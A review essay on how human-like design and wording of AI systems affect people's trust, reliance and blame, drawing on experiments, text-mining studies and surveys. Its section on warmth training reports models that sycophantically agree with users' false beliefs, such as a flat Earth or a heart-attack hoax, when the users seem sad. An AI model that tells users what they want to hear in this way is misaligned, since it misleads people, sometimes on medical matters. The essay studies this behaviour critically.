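In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University took experiments from social psychology and replaced one of the people with a computer. In one experiment, a computer taught participants some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Participants who rated the teaching on that same computer gave it higher marks than those who used a different one, much as people are kinder to a colleague who asks in person how a talk went. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the results published in 1994, people followed norms of politeness, applied gender stereotypes and readily saw the computers as agents, although they knew they were dealing with machines.

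Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that people respond to computers socially without thinking about it. A few social cues trigger a familiar habit, even in people who do not believe that computers have feelings. A questionnaire could miss the effect, because people who have just been polite to a computer can sincerely deny that computers deserve politeness. The tutoring experiment assigned people to computers at random, so it supports a causal conclusion about politeness, but it did not test whether people would rely on a computer's advice.

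It isn't clear how much of this still holds. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, cite a recent direct replication with familiar desktop computers that found narrower effects and suggested that novelty may have mattered. Akbulut and colleagues describe a revised theory, in which people behave more or less socially towards a technology depending on its human cues. A chatbot has many more of these cues than a desktop computer, so people may have stopped being polite to desktop computers and started being polite to chatbots.

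### A self-driving car with a voice

Waytz, Heafner and Epley tested trust more directly in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014). Some participants drove a car in a simulator, others rode in a self-driving car, and a third group rode in a self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. Bownds (2014) notes in a blog post that the simulation included an unavoidable collision.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers’ Trust*, people in the talking car reported more trust and, judging by their heart rates, stayed calmer during the accident. They also blamed the car and those connected with it less. Hou and colleagues found no change in blame when they altered only the wording of articles about AI, so humanlike behaviour may protect a company from blame better than humanlike description does.

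The researchers randomized the humanlike features as a bundle, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the voice, for example, from that of the name. They measured passengers' stated trust and bodily reactions, but could not measure reliance because passengers had no advice to accept or reject. They also could not measure whether trust was well calibrated, because all passengers had the same unavoidable crash, whether they were calm or nervous.

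### Seeming human without gaining trust

A much larger experiment with a chatbot found that humanlike features had no direct effect on trust. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, randomly assigned 1,256 people to one of eight versions of a financial adviser. Each version had a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a bot number, and a friendly or machine-like way of conversing. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how humanlike the adviser seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky its recommendation was.

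Friendly conversation raised the average humanlikeness rating from 3.71 to 4.00, and the photo raised it from 3.75 to 3.95. The name "David" made no difference. None of these features, alone or together, significantly changed trust in the adviser's competence or emotional trust in it.

The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that anthropomorphism lowers perceived risk by increasing trust. This claim rests on correlations. People who found the adviser more humanlike also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for emotional trust. Such correlations would also appear if some participants gave high ratings to everything or happened to like the advice. The claim also leaves out part of the result. Trust in the adviser's competence was associated with lower perceived risk, but overall, people who found the adviser more humanlike rated its recommendation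 as slightly riskier.

The experiment can't rule out a small effect on trust. Each extra point of perceived humanlikeness went with about 0.2 points more trust in the adviser's competence, and friendly conversation added only 0.29 points of perceived humanlikeness. Even if the whole correlation were causal, friendly conversation would raise this kind of trust by about 0.06 points, which an experiment of this size would usually miss.

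Mao and colleagues also found that visible features had little effect on users' ratings. They showed 270 Reddit users an assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant displayed either a summary alone or a summary, topic tags and a fact-check, with or without a panel explaining the analysis. The researchers tested the effects of the extra functions and the panel on six ratings each. Twelve independent tests would have an almost even chance of producing at least one "significant" result even if neither feature had any effect, so they corrected for this. After the correction, the only significant effect was that people who saw three functions thought the assistant had more functions.

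The researchers did not design any version of the Reddit assistant to seem more human than another, so the study's findings about anthropomorphism are correlational, and it measured only stated trust. People who saw the assistant as more like a person also rated it as more benevolent. After the researchers adjusted for how intelligent people thought the assistant was, those people did not reliably rate it as more honest or more able. A single trust score would have combined these judgements, even though believing that an assistant means well is a poor reason to accept its fact-check.

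Another study from the same group suggests a source for some of these correlations. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 306 people judged the output of a plain-text translation tool with no face, voice or personality. For simple stories, they gave higher ratings to translations that kept more of the original. After seeing those translations, they also trusted the tool more and credited it with more humanlike abilities, such as understanding and planning. Better translations seem to have raised both trust and anthropomorphism, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

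### Saying and doing

*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviews 53 studies of trust in robots and other agents that might seem eerie because they are almost human. Most of the studies used still images or imagined situations, and most measured trust only by asking people about it. But the review also describes a 2019 experiment in which Philipp Kulms and Stefan Kopp compared what people said about an agent with whether they took its advice during a task. People reported more trust when the agent looked more human, but they followed its advice according to how good the advice was. With a questionnaire alone, Kulms and Kopp would have concluded that people rely more on an agent that looks human.

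Stated trust can also fall without a significant change in behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links the claims in an AI's answers about research papers to the evidence for them. Its 26 participants reported less trust in language models with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that several participants edited the answers little because they were short of time. The study did not test humanlike design, but it suggests that making users more suspicious may not be enough to make them more careful.

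### "I'm not sure, but..."

A chatbot's expressions of confidence can change reliance a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
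| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Nearly all the percentages in the full list are multiples of four, so each phrase probably received about 25 judgements. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little. These figures measure reliance but not calibration, since they don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, did separate them. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine. The answers were taken from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were right. One group saw them without any expression of doubt. For another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose the hedged answers at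 random, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong. A fourth group had no AI, and all four groups could search the internet.

| Group | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 3.25 | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedge | 2.91 | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
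| Impersonal hedge | 3.36 | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

(The percentages come from separate statistical models, so the last two columns don't average exactly to the overall figure. The group without AI never saw its answers, so its "agreement" is how often people reached the same answer by themselves.)

People who saw no hedges were more willing to use the system and agreed with it more often than people who saw first-person hedges, but their accuracy was nine points lower. Almost all the difference came from questions the AI got wrong. Over-reliance was 67 percent without hedges and 52 percent with first-person hedges, while under-reliance was 10 to 12 percent in both groups. A company that measured only willingness to use the system would have chosen the version that led to more mistakes.

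The group without AI did best. This is less damning than it sounds, because an assistant that is right on half of a set of yes-or-no questions is no better than a coin. Hedging at random could do harm with a better assistant. Within the first-person group, people got 52.0 percent of questions right when the AI was wrong and hedged, against 43.6 percent when it was wrong and didn't. When the AI was right, a hedge lowered accuracy from about 92.9 to 89.2 percent. If p is the share of answers that the assistant gets right, the gain and the loss balance when

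8.4 × (1 − p) = 3.7 × p

which gives p ≈ 0.69. If these differences carried over to other systems, hedging at random would stop helping once an assistant was right about 70 percent of the time. Above that, hedges need to appear mainly on wrong answers.

It is less certain that the word "I" matters. First-person hedges reduced agreement and raised accuracy more than impersonal ones did, but of the differences between the two groups, only the one in willingness to use the system was significant. Average ratings of the system's humanlikeness ranged only from 3.00 to 3.13 out of 5 across the three groups, so people did not report seeing the first-person version as more human. (One participant in that group did call it "he".)

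The pronoun may instead have changed the claim. "I'm not sure" suggests that the doubt comes from the system's limitations rather than from unclear evidence, as in "It's not clear". In the first-person group, 20.7 percent of people attributed the doubt to the system's limitations, compared with 7.4 percent in the impersonal group. Researchers could test whether a warning that makes the same claim without "I", such as "This system often gets such questions wrong", works as well.

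Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with a program called ShapeBot, in which people's reliance on the program depended on whether it wrote "I think" or "ShapeBot thinks", and on whether it used "thinks" or "knows". They warn that if "I" strengthens an expression of doubt, it may strengthen unjustified confidence too.

### Reasoning on display

Many chatbots now let users read some of a model's written reasoning, or a summary of it. Reading this text can affect what users do, whether or not it reflects the model's computation.

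*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. A visible contradiction can therefore help readers, and a developer who polishes the displayed reasoning may remove one of the few signs that an answer is wrong. Because the experiment measured reliance on correct and incorrect answers separately, it provides evidence about calibration, but it did not vary how humanlike the explanations were.

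The explanation panel in Mao and colleagues' Reddit experiment had almost no effect on how intelligent the assistant seemed. This was a weak test of explanations, because the panel was brief and about a quarter of the people who had it later said the assistant had given no explanation.

Longer reasoning is harder to judge. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) notes that explanations often make a system seem more reliable even when they are wrong. The study varies both the correctness of the displayed reasoning and how confident it sounds, to test whether people respond to the argument or to the tone. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gives some participants a full reasoning trace and others a summary. It asks them how much they trust the system and whether the reasoning helped them understand how the model reached its answer. A "yes" to the second question shows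 only that people felt they understood. A trusting reader could also have answered "yes" about the networks that solved mazes while writing out searches through different mazes.

These designs change the text that people see. To test the effect of the word "thinking" alone, a researcher could show everyone the same text, headed "Thinking" for one group and "Intermediate text" for another, and count the wrong answers each group accepts.

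### Models trained to be warm

Training a language model to sound warmer can make its answers worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

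The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent, depending on the model and the test. Warmth training added 7.4 percentage points on average. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30.) The increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest on general knowledge, at 4.9. It also depended on what else the user wrote:

| User's message | Extra errors after warmth training |
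|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| With an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| With admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| With a mistaken belief | 11 points |

In one example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute's research summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives a more dangerous example, in which a user asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack and a warm model may treat this hoax as an interesting idea.

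Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The changes in the cold models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but their error rates still rose by 7.0 points after adjusting for length. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the extra errors. Asking for warmth in a system prompt, without any training, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

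No users took part in these accuracy tests, so the tests measured neither trust nor reliance. But warmth could harm users even without changing their behaviour, because warm models give more wrong answers. Someone who accepts three quarters of a model's wrong answers would accept five or six more per hundred questions from the average warm model than from the original. If warmth also made people less critical, the harm would be greater. To measure both effects, a researcher could give people either the original or the warm version of a model and record which answers they accept. Newer models would be best for this, since all five tested here date from 2024.

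### The case for humanlike design

Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, argue that researchers have focused too much on the risks. (They are not the Xiao and colleagues who tested expert roles.) They cite studies in which humanlike agents improved adherence in virtual medical consultations, strengthened the working relationship between psychiatric patients and their therapists, and made legal reasoning accessible to people without legal training. They also argue that familiar conversation makes complicated systems easier to use.

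These are important benefits, especially for people who would otherwise give up on a treatment or a legal form. But adherence is a kind of reliance, so a study that measures adherence needs to report how good the advice was.

Humanlike features can also make people more or less comfortable. Akbulut and colleagues cite evidence that a realistic voice increases emotional trust and the feeling that somebody is there. They also cite research suggesting that humanlike robots can make patients ashamed, and so reluctant to reveal important information. Some people may find it easier to describe an embarrassing symptom to something that is obviously a machine. Some users who had grown fond of a voice assistant were reluctant to replace it with an equally capable one. Such attachment offers some comfort, but it also benefits the seller.

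In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people used sliders to adjust a chatbot's personality while discussing stress, a nightmare or a difficult team. Participants found the chatbot more humanlike and reported more trust. The study was exploratory and measured stated trust. It doesn't show that the humanlikeness produced the trust, because people may like a system they can control.

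A friendly legal assistant will surely be easier to understand than a statute. The right comparison is with a short, impersonal explanation in everyday words, and an experiment could make it by testing what readers understood from each.

Xiao and colleagues recommend matching the strength of a system's human cues to its competence. This is sensible for a first impression, but a system's voice and name stay the same while its competence varies from one question to the next. A system that is excellent at arithmetic and poor at case law will sound equally human on both. To calibrate their trust, users need signals that change with the answer, such as a hedge or a source, and these can be humanlike or impersonal.

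### Taking the human phrasing out

Developers could edit humanlike output if it causes harm. In *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025), 350 people marked whatever seemed human in chatbot replies and rewrote the replies to sound less human. Two people read each of the 700 replies, and at least one of them found something humanlike in about 80 percent of the replies. The researchers also reviewed 11 earlier papers that proposed such edits, only five of which had tested whether the edits made a system seem less human.

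A single phrase can create several impressions. "I'm sorry" suggests an emotion, sympathy for the user and a self that feels both. Cheng and colleagues give the example "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?", which might need three edits to remove the first-person pronoun, the expression of sympathy and the question about the user. Removing the question could make a medical chatbot less useful, since it may need the answer.

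Participants also marked expressions of uncertainty as humanlike, from "maybe" to "Confidence: 100%", because these suggested that the system could consider whether it was right. An editor who deleted everything the participants marked would therefore delete the first-person hedges that raised accuracy by nine points in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Impersonal hedges might keep some of that benefit, though they did not raise accuracy significantly in that experiment.

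Removing warmth seems to do less harm, at least to accuracy. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained on cold replies made about as many mistakes as the originals, or fewer. These figures don't show whether a distressed user would find the cold replies helpful or would stop reading them.

Developers can therefore cut sympathy and small talk without making answers less accurate, but they need to keep the information that a humanlike phrase contains. For example, changing "I'm not sure" to "It's not clear" makes a model sound less like a person, but if the sources are clear and the model has handled them badly, the new phrase wrongly implies that the sources are unclear.

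## Surveys and text collections on how people talk about AI

Researchers choose the wording in experiments, so to find out which words people choose for themselves, they have analyzed large collections of papers and news articles and asked thousands of Americans what AI is like.

### Counting human wording by its pronouns

English speakers normally call a person "he" or "she" and a thing "it". Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, turned this habit into a measure of how human a sentence makes a system sound. Their program hides the system's name, and a language model called RoBERTa, which fills gaps in text, estimates how likely each pronoun is to fit there. The score of a sentence s is

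A(s) = ln [P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns)]

A score of zero means "he" or "she" is as likely as "it". Each point above zero multiplies the odds of a human pronoun by about 2.7.

One high-scoring sentence begins, "When a job arrives, the system must decide whether to admit it". Suppose that, with "the system" hidden, RoBERTa gives "he" a probability of 30 percent, "she" 6 percent and "it" 12 percent. The score is ln(0.36 / 0.12) = ln 3, or about 1.1. If the gap came before "runs a rule that admits or rejects the job", the human pronouns might get 3 percent together and "it" 30 percent, for a score of about −2.3. (All these probabilities are illustrative.)

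Cheng and colleagues scored three sets of texts for anthropomorphism: about 600,000 abstracts of computer science and statistics papers from 2007 to 2023, 55,000 abstracts from computational linguistics, and 14,000 news headlines that cited papers from the first set. Most sentences scored far below zero. The average in a random sample was −3.28, meaning "it" was about 27 times as likely as a human pronoun. But scores rose over the years in both sets of papers, and papers about language models scored higher than others. Headlines scored higher than abstracts but showed no significant rise over time. Among the ten largest research fields, only machine learning became more anthropomorphic, so part of the overall rise reflects the growing number of machine learning papers.

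Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, extended the measurements to December 2024. They counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above zero. In two years, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34 to 40 percent among computer science abstracts that mention a system, network or model, and from just over 40 to 48 percent among those about large language models.

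The "at least one sentence" measure can mislead, because an abstract that mentions models more often is more likely to count as anthropomorphic. Suppose each sentence about a model has a 10 percent chance of scoring above zero. An abstract with four such sentences then has a 34 percent chance of counting as anthropomorphic, and one with five has a 41 percent chance. Writers could therefore cause a rise of this size by mentioning models more often, without describing them in more human terms.

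The pronoun test also can't distinguish a claim from its denial. Another high-scoring example is "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes". A warning against anthropomorphism can thus count as anthropomorphism, which may be one reason Ibrahim and Cheng found some of the highest rates in papers on ethics.

### Checking the count by hand

*AnthroSet* (Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer, 2025) compared AnthroScore's labels with hand labels for 600 examples from research abstracts. On the verbs and adjectives tested, AnthroScore's positive results were always right, but it missed most of the wording that made AI sound human. It caught only about 2 percent of phrases like "ChatGPT's cognitive abilities", because it hides the whole phrase, including the words that make it sound human. The comparison was a little harsh on AnthroScore because only scores above 1 counted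 as positive. Still, a rival program trained on nineteenth-century writing about machines did better in every category.

An undercount need not distort a trend if the program misses the same share of cases every year. The trend would be misleading if writers shifted from "the model's reasoning", which the program tends to miss, to "the model reasons", which it is more likely to catch.

Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, had people label every claim in about 600 computational linguistics abstracts and 49 news articles. Wording labelled "explicit" included verbs such as "understands" and "knows". Wording labelled "ambiguous" included "learnt" and "predicted", which an expert will read as technical terms but a newcomer may take literally.

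| | Paper abstracts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with explicit human wording | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| Claims with ambiguous wording | 19.8% | 17.2% |
| Documents with any explicit wording | 12.6% | 46.9% |
| Documents with wording of either kind | 64% | 88% |

(The paper's summary gives 74 percent for abstracts in the last row, but its detailed counts give 64.) Overall, journalists used human wording in about 24 percent of claims and researchers in about 23 percent, though journalists used more of the explicit kind. The gaps are larger per document partly because the average news article contained 15 claims and the average abstract six.

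AnthroScore's results correlated with these labels at only 0.19. A model that Shardlow and colleagues trained on their own labels reached 0.52, and its results also showed a rise over time at every conference and journal they examined. The rise in research papers is fairly credible because two rather different methods show the same direction, but its size is much less certain.

### The press after ChatGPT

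In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. To find sentences that describe AI as thinking, feeling or speaking, they used FrameNet, a database that Inie and colleagues also used for two of their categories.

The number of sentences that used human wording for AI rose from 190 to 1,011, but their share of all sentences about AI fell from 3.22 to 2.33 percent. Sites published about six times as many articles about AI, so an ordinary reader saw human wording far more often than before, although someone who read only articles about AI saw it a little less often.

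Much of the fall comes from a cliché of 2022, when news sites often ran celebrities' photos through image generators and published the results under lines such as "Here's what AI thinks she'll look like at 50, 60, and 70". Such lines account for between a fifth and a quarter of the 190 early sentences, and for 6 to 9 percent of a sample of the later ones. Without them, the shares would be roughly 2.5 and 2.2 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

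The articles' claims about AI changed more than their verbs did. Ryazanov and colleagues hand-labelled sentences that mentioned danger, and the share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two thirds. In the randomized reading experiment, an alarming text shifted readers' opinions, while describing AI with human verbs had no clear effect. So if newspapers changed anyone's mind about AI in 2023, their warnings are a more likely cause than their choice of verbs.

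*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (2026) covers 18,032 English-language articles published from 2022 to 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. Language that describes AI as having a mind appeared in the coverage but did not dominate it, and its use varied more between outlets than between regions.

### Twelve thousand metaphors

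For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues recruited about 1,000 Americans a month between May 2023 and August 2024, with a few months missing. (Myra Cheng also led the work on AnthroScore.) They asked each person to give "the best metaphor for how AI works" by completing the phrase "AI is like" in their own words. The researchers removed answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's, grouped the remaining 11,790 with software, and merged the groups by hand into 20 types.

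People most often compared AI to a tool or a brain (10 percent each), followed by a search engine, an assistant and a robot. Only 57 people compared it to a thief. Over the period, people became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or a search engine.

The researchers also scored each metaphor for human-likeness, warmth and competence. They used AnthroScore to measure human-likeness. On this measure, "AI is a teacher" counts as human because "He is a teacher" is more probable than "It is a teacher". For warmth and competence, they measured how close a metaphor's meaning was to lists of words that psychologists associate with each quality. Human-likeness rose by 34 percent and warmth by 41 percent, while competence fell by 8 percent.

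Some scores are plainly wrong. The complaint "It grinds my gears" scored as warm, and "Like an imaginary friend" scored as cold. The pronoun test may also miss "AI is like a human brain", since people call a brain "it". These errors matter less in an average over thousands of answers, and the shift from computers to teachers and friends is visible without any scoring.

The shift might reflect changes in the products rather than a growing illusion. ChatGPT was six months old when the survey began, and companies kept making chatbots more conversational. People who said "search engine" in 2023 and people who said "assistant" in 2024 may both have described the products of the time accurately. The survey also questioned different people each month, so it doesn't show that any individual changed their mind.

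### Metaphors, trust and willingness to adopt AI

After giving a metaphor, participants answered questions about their trust in AI and their willingness to use it. Cheng and colleagues write that the metaphors "strongly predict" both, and report that their full model explains 21 percent of the variation in trust and 18 percent in willingness. But the date, people's demographics and their use of AI alone explained 12 and 10 percent, so adding the metaphors and their scores contributed about 9 and 8 percentage points.

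Use of AI was the strongest predictor of trust in it, followed by the warmth and competence of the metaphor people used for it. The metaphor's human-likeness also predicted more trust, but less strongly. "God" and "brain" were associated with higher trust, and "thief" with lower trust even though a thief is a person.

Differences between groups fit even less well with the idea that human words bring trust:

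| Group | Compared with | Trust and willingness to adopt | Human-likeness of metaphors | Competence of metaphors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and non-binary people | Men | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Non-white people | White people | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Older people | People aged 18 to 37 | Higher | Higher | Lower |

The trust comparison in the first row is for women. Trust didn't consistently rise with how human or competent a group's metaphors made AI seem. All three groups used more human metaphors, but women trusted AI less, and older people trusted it more while choosing metaphors that implied less competence. Cheng and colleagues worry that groups who use more human metaphors are at greater risk of relying on AI too much. That is possible, but the survey didn't measure whether anyone accepted a wrong answer.

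### Why a warm word needn't cause trust

People who already trust AI may choose warmer words for it. Using AI may also lead people both to trust it and to choose warmer words. Suppose that 100 people use AI often and 100 rarely. Half of the frequent users and 10 percent of the rare users choose a warm metaphor. Whichever metaphor they choose, 60 percent of the frequent users and 20 percent of the rare users trust AI. Overall, 53 percent of the people who choose warm metaphors trust AI, compared with 34 percent of the rest, even though the choice of metaphor has no effect on trust.

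Cheng and colleagues adjusted for AI use, which they measured by asking which of eight AI products people had heard of or used. Their measure doesn't cover how well the products worked. If a chatbot fixed someone's spreadsheet, that success could lead the person both to trust it and to call it an assistant. The researchers accept that their data can't establish causes, yet they advise people to think of AI as a "tool" instead of a "genie" or a "god", which would change people's trust in AI only if the metaphor itself affects trust.

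In both the survey and the randomized description experiments, what a description implies about a system's warmth and ability seems to matter more than whether it sounds human.

The experiment and the survey differ in their results on competence. In Khadpe and colleagues' experiment, describing a chatbot as competent attracted people beforehand but left them less willing to keep using it afterwards. In the survey, metaphors that implied competence were associated with more willingness to use AI, though many participants had already tried it. The results are compatible if good experiences led survey participants to see AI as competent, because Khadpe and colleagues' participants received the description before using the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the fall in competence scores fits the experiment's finding that people prefer AI with less competent metaphors, but their own results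 on trust suggest the opposite.

### What "learning" and "memory" mean to users

A metaphor shows only roughly what someone believes a system does. One participant wrote that AI works like a child that "absorbs and learns from those around it". This person might think that a chatbot's weights change after every conversation, that the chatbot saves notes about each user, or that a company trained it on human writing. The metaphor fits all three beliefs, but only the first is wrong about a typical chatbot.

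Readers also disagree about whether such terms are anthropomorphic. In a study by Ryazanov and colleagues, two annotators labelled the same news sentences and agreed on only about 60 to 65 percent of them. The annotator trained in computer science tended to see established technical terms, such as "machine learning", or no anthropomorphism, while the social scientist tended to see stronger kinds of anthropomorphism. Engineers may therefore misjudge how the public will read a feature's name.

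A survey of product terms could ask users what they think each term implies about how the product works. For example, it could ask whether what you tell an assistant with "memory" can change the answers it gives to strangers, or whether the text under "thinking" is a complete record of how the assistant reached its answer.

### Who gets the blame

Brookings applies the accountability argument mainly to law and policy. A rule that refers to a decision "AI makes" blurs the difference between a program producing a score and an official acting on it. People chose the training data, the threshold for rejection and how the score is used, and the fault may lie in any of those choices. Brookings recommends keeping "decide" for what people or institutions do. A statute could name the contractor who deploys a face-matching algorithm, the developer who trained it and the thresholds that apply, instead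 of using the phrase "AI verifies identity".

People sometimes question the chatbot instead of the company behind it. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji describe users who asked the chatbot Grok why the social network X had temporarily banned it. Grok gave them inconsistent explanations, and Elon Musk then wrote that it "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". In another case, a mother asked ChatGPT to "self-report what went wrong" after her son became delusional while using it, and it produced long passages that read like a confession. Such text can look like the result of an investigation even when nobody has examined the logs. But a chatbot designed to answer in the first person encourages these questions, however the press describes it.

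There is little survey evidence that describing AI in human terms changes whom people blame for harm. In the reading experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, anthropomorphic wording did not noticeably change how people ranked users, developers and AI systems by responsibility for harm.

However, a ranking can miss changes in how much blame people assign. Someone who moved from giving the developer 80 percent of the blame to giving it 45 percent, with the rest split between the user and the AI, would still rank the developer first. Asking people to divide 100 points of blame would detect that change. Listing "the AI system itself" as a possible culprit may also have encouraged both groups to treat it as one.

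Even a study that found no effect on the public wouldn't refute Brookings, because a badly worded statute can cause trouble without misleading voters. Courts have to apply the text, and companies' lawyers will look for gaps in it. But a law can use the phrase "the system decides" and still state clearly who must test the system and who is liable when it fails. Brookings notes that many state laws already name who must test, disclose and monitor. A fairer test would be to give lawyers two drafts of the same law, one with "the system decides" and one with "the agency decides using the system's score", and ask whom an injured person could sue. If their answers differed only when the draft left out who was responsible, legislators should worry more about that omission than about the verb.
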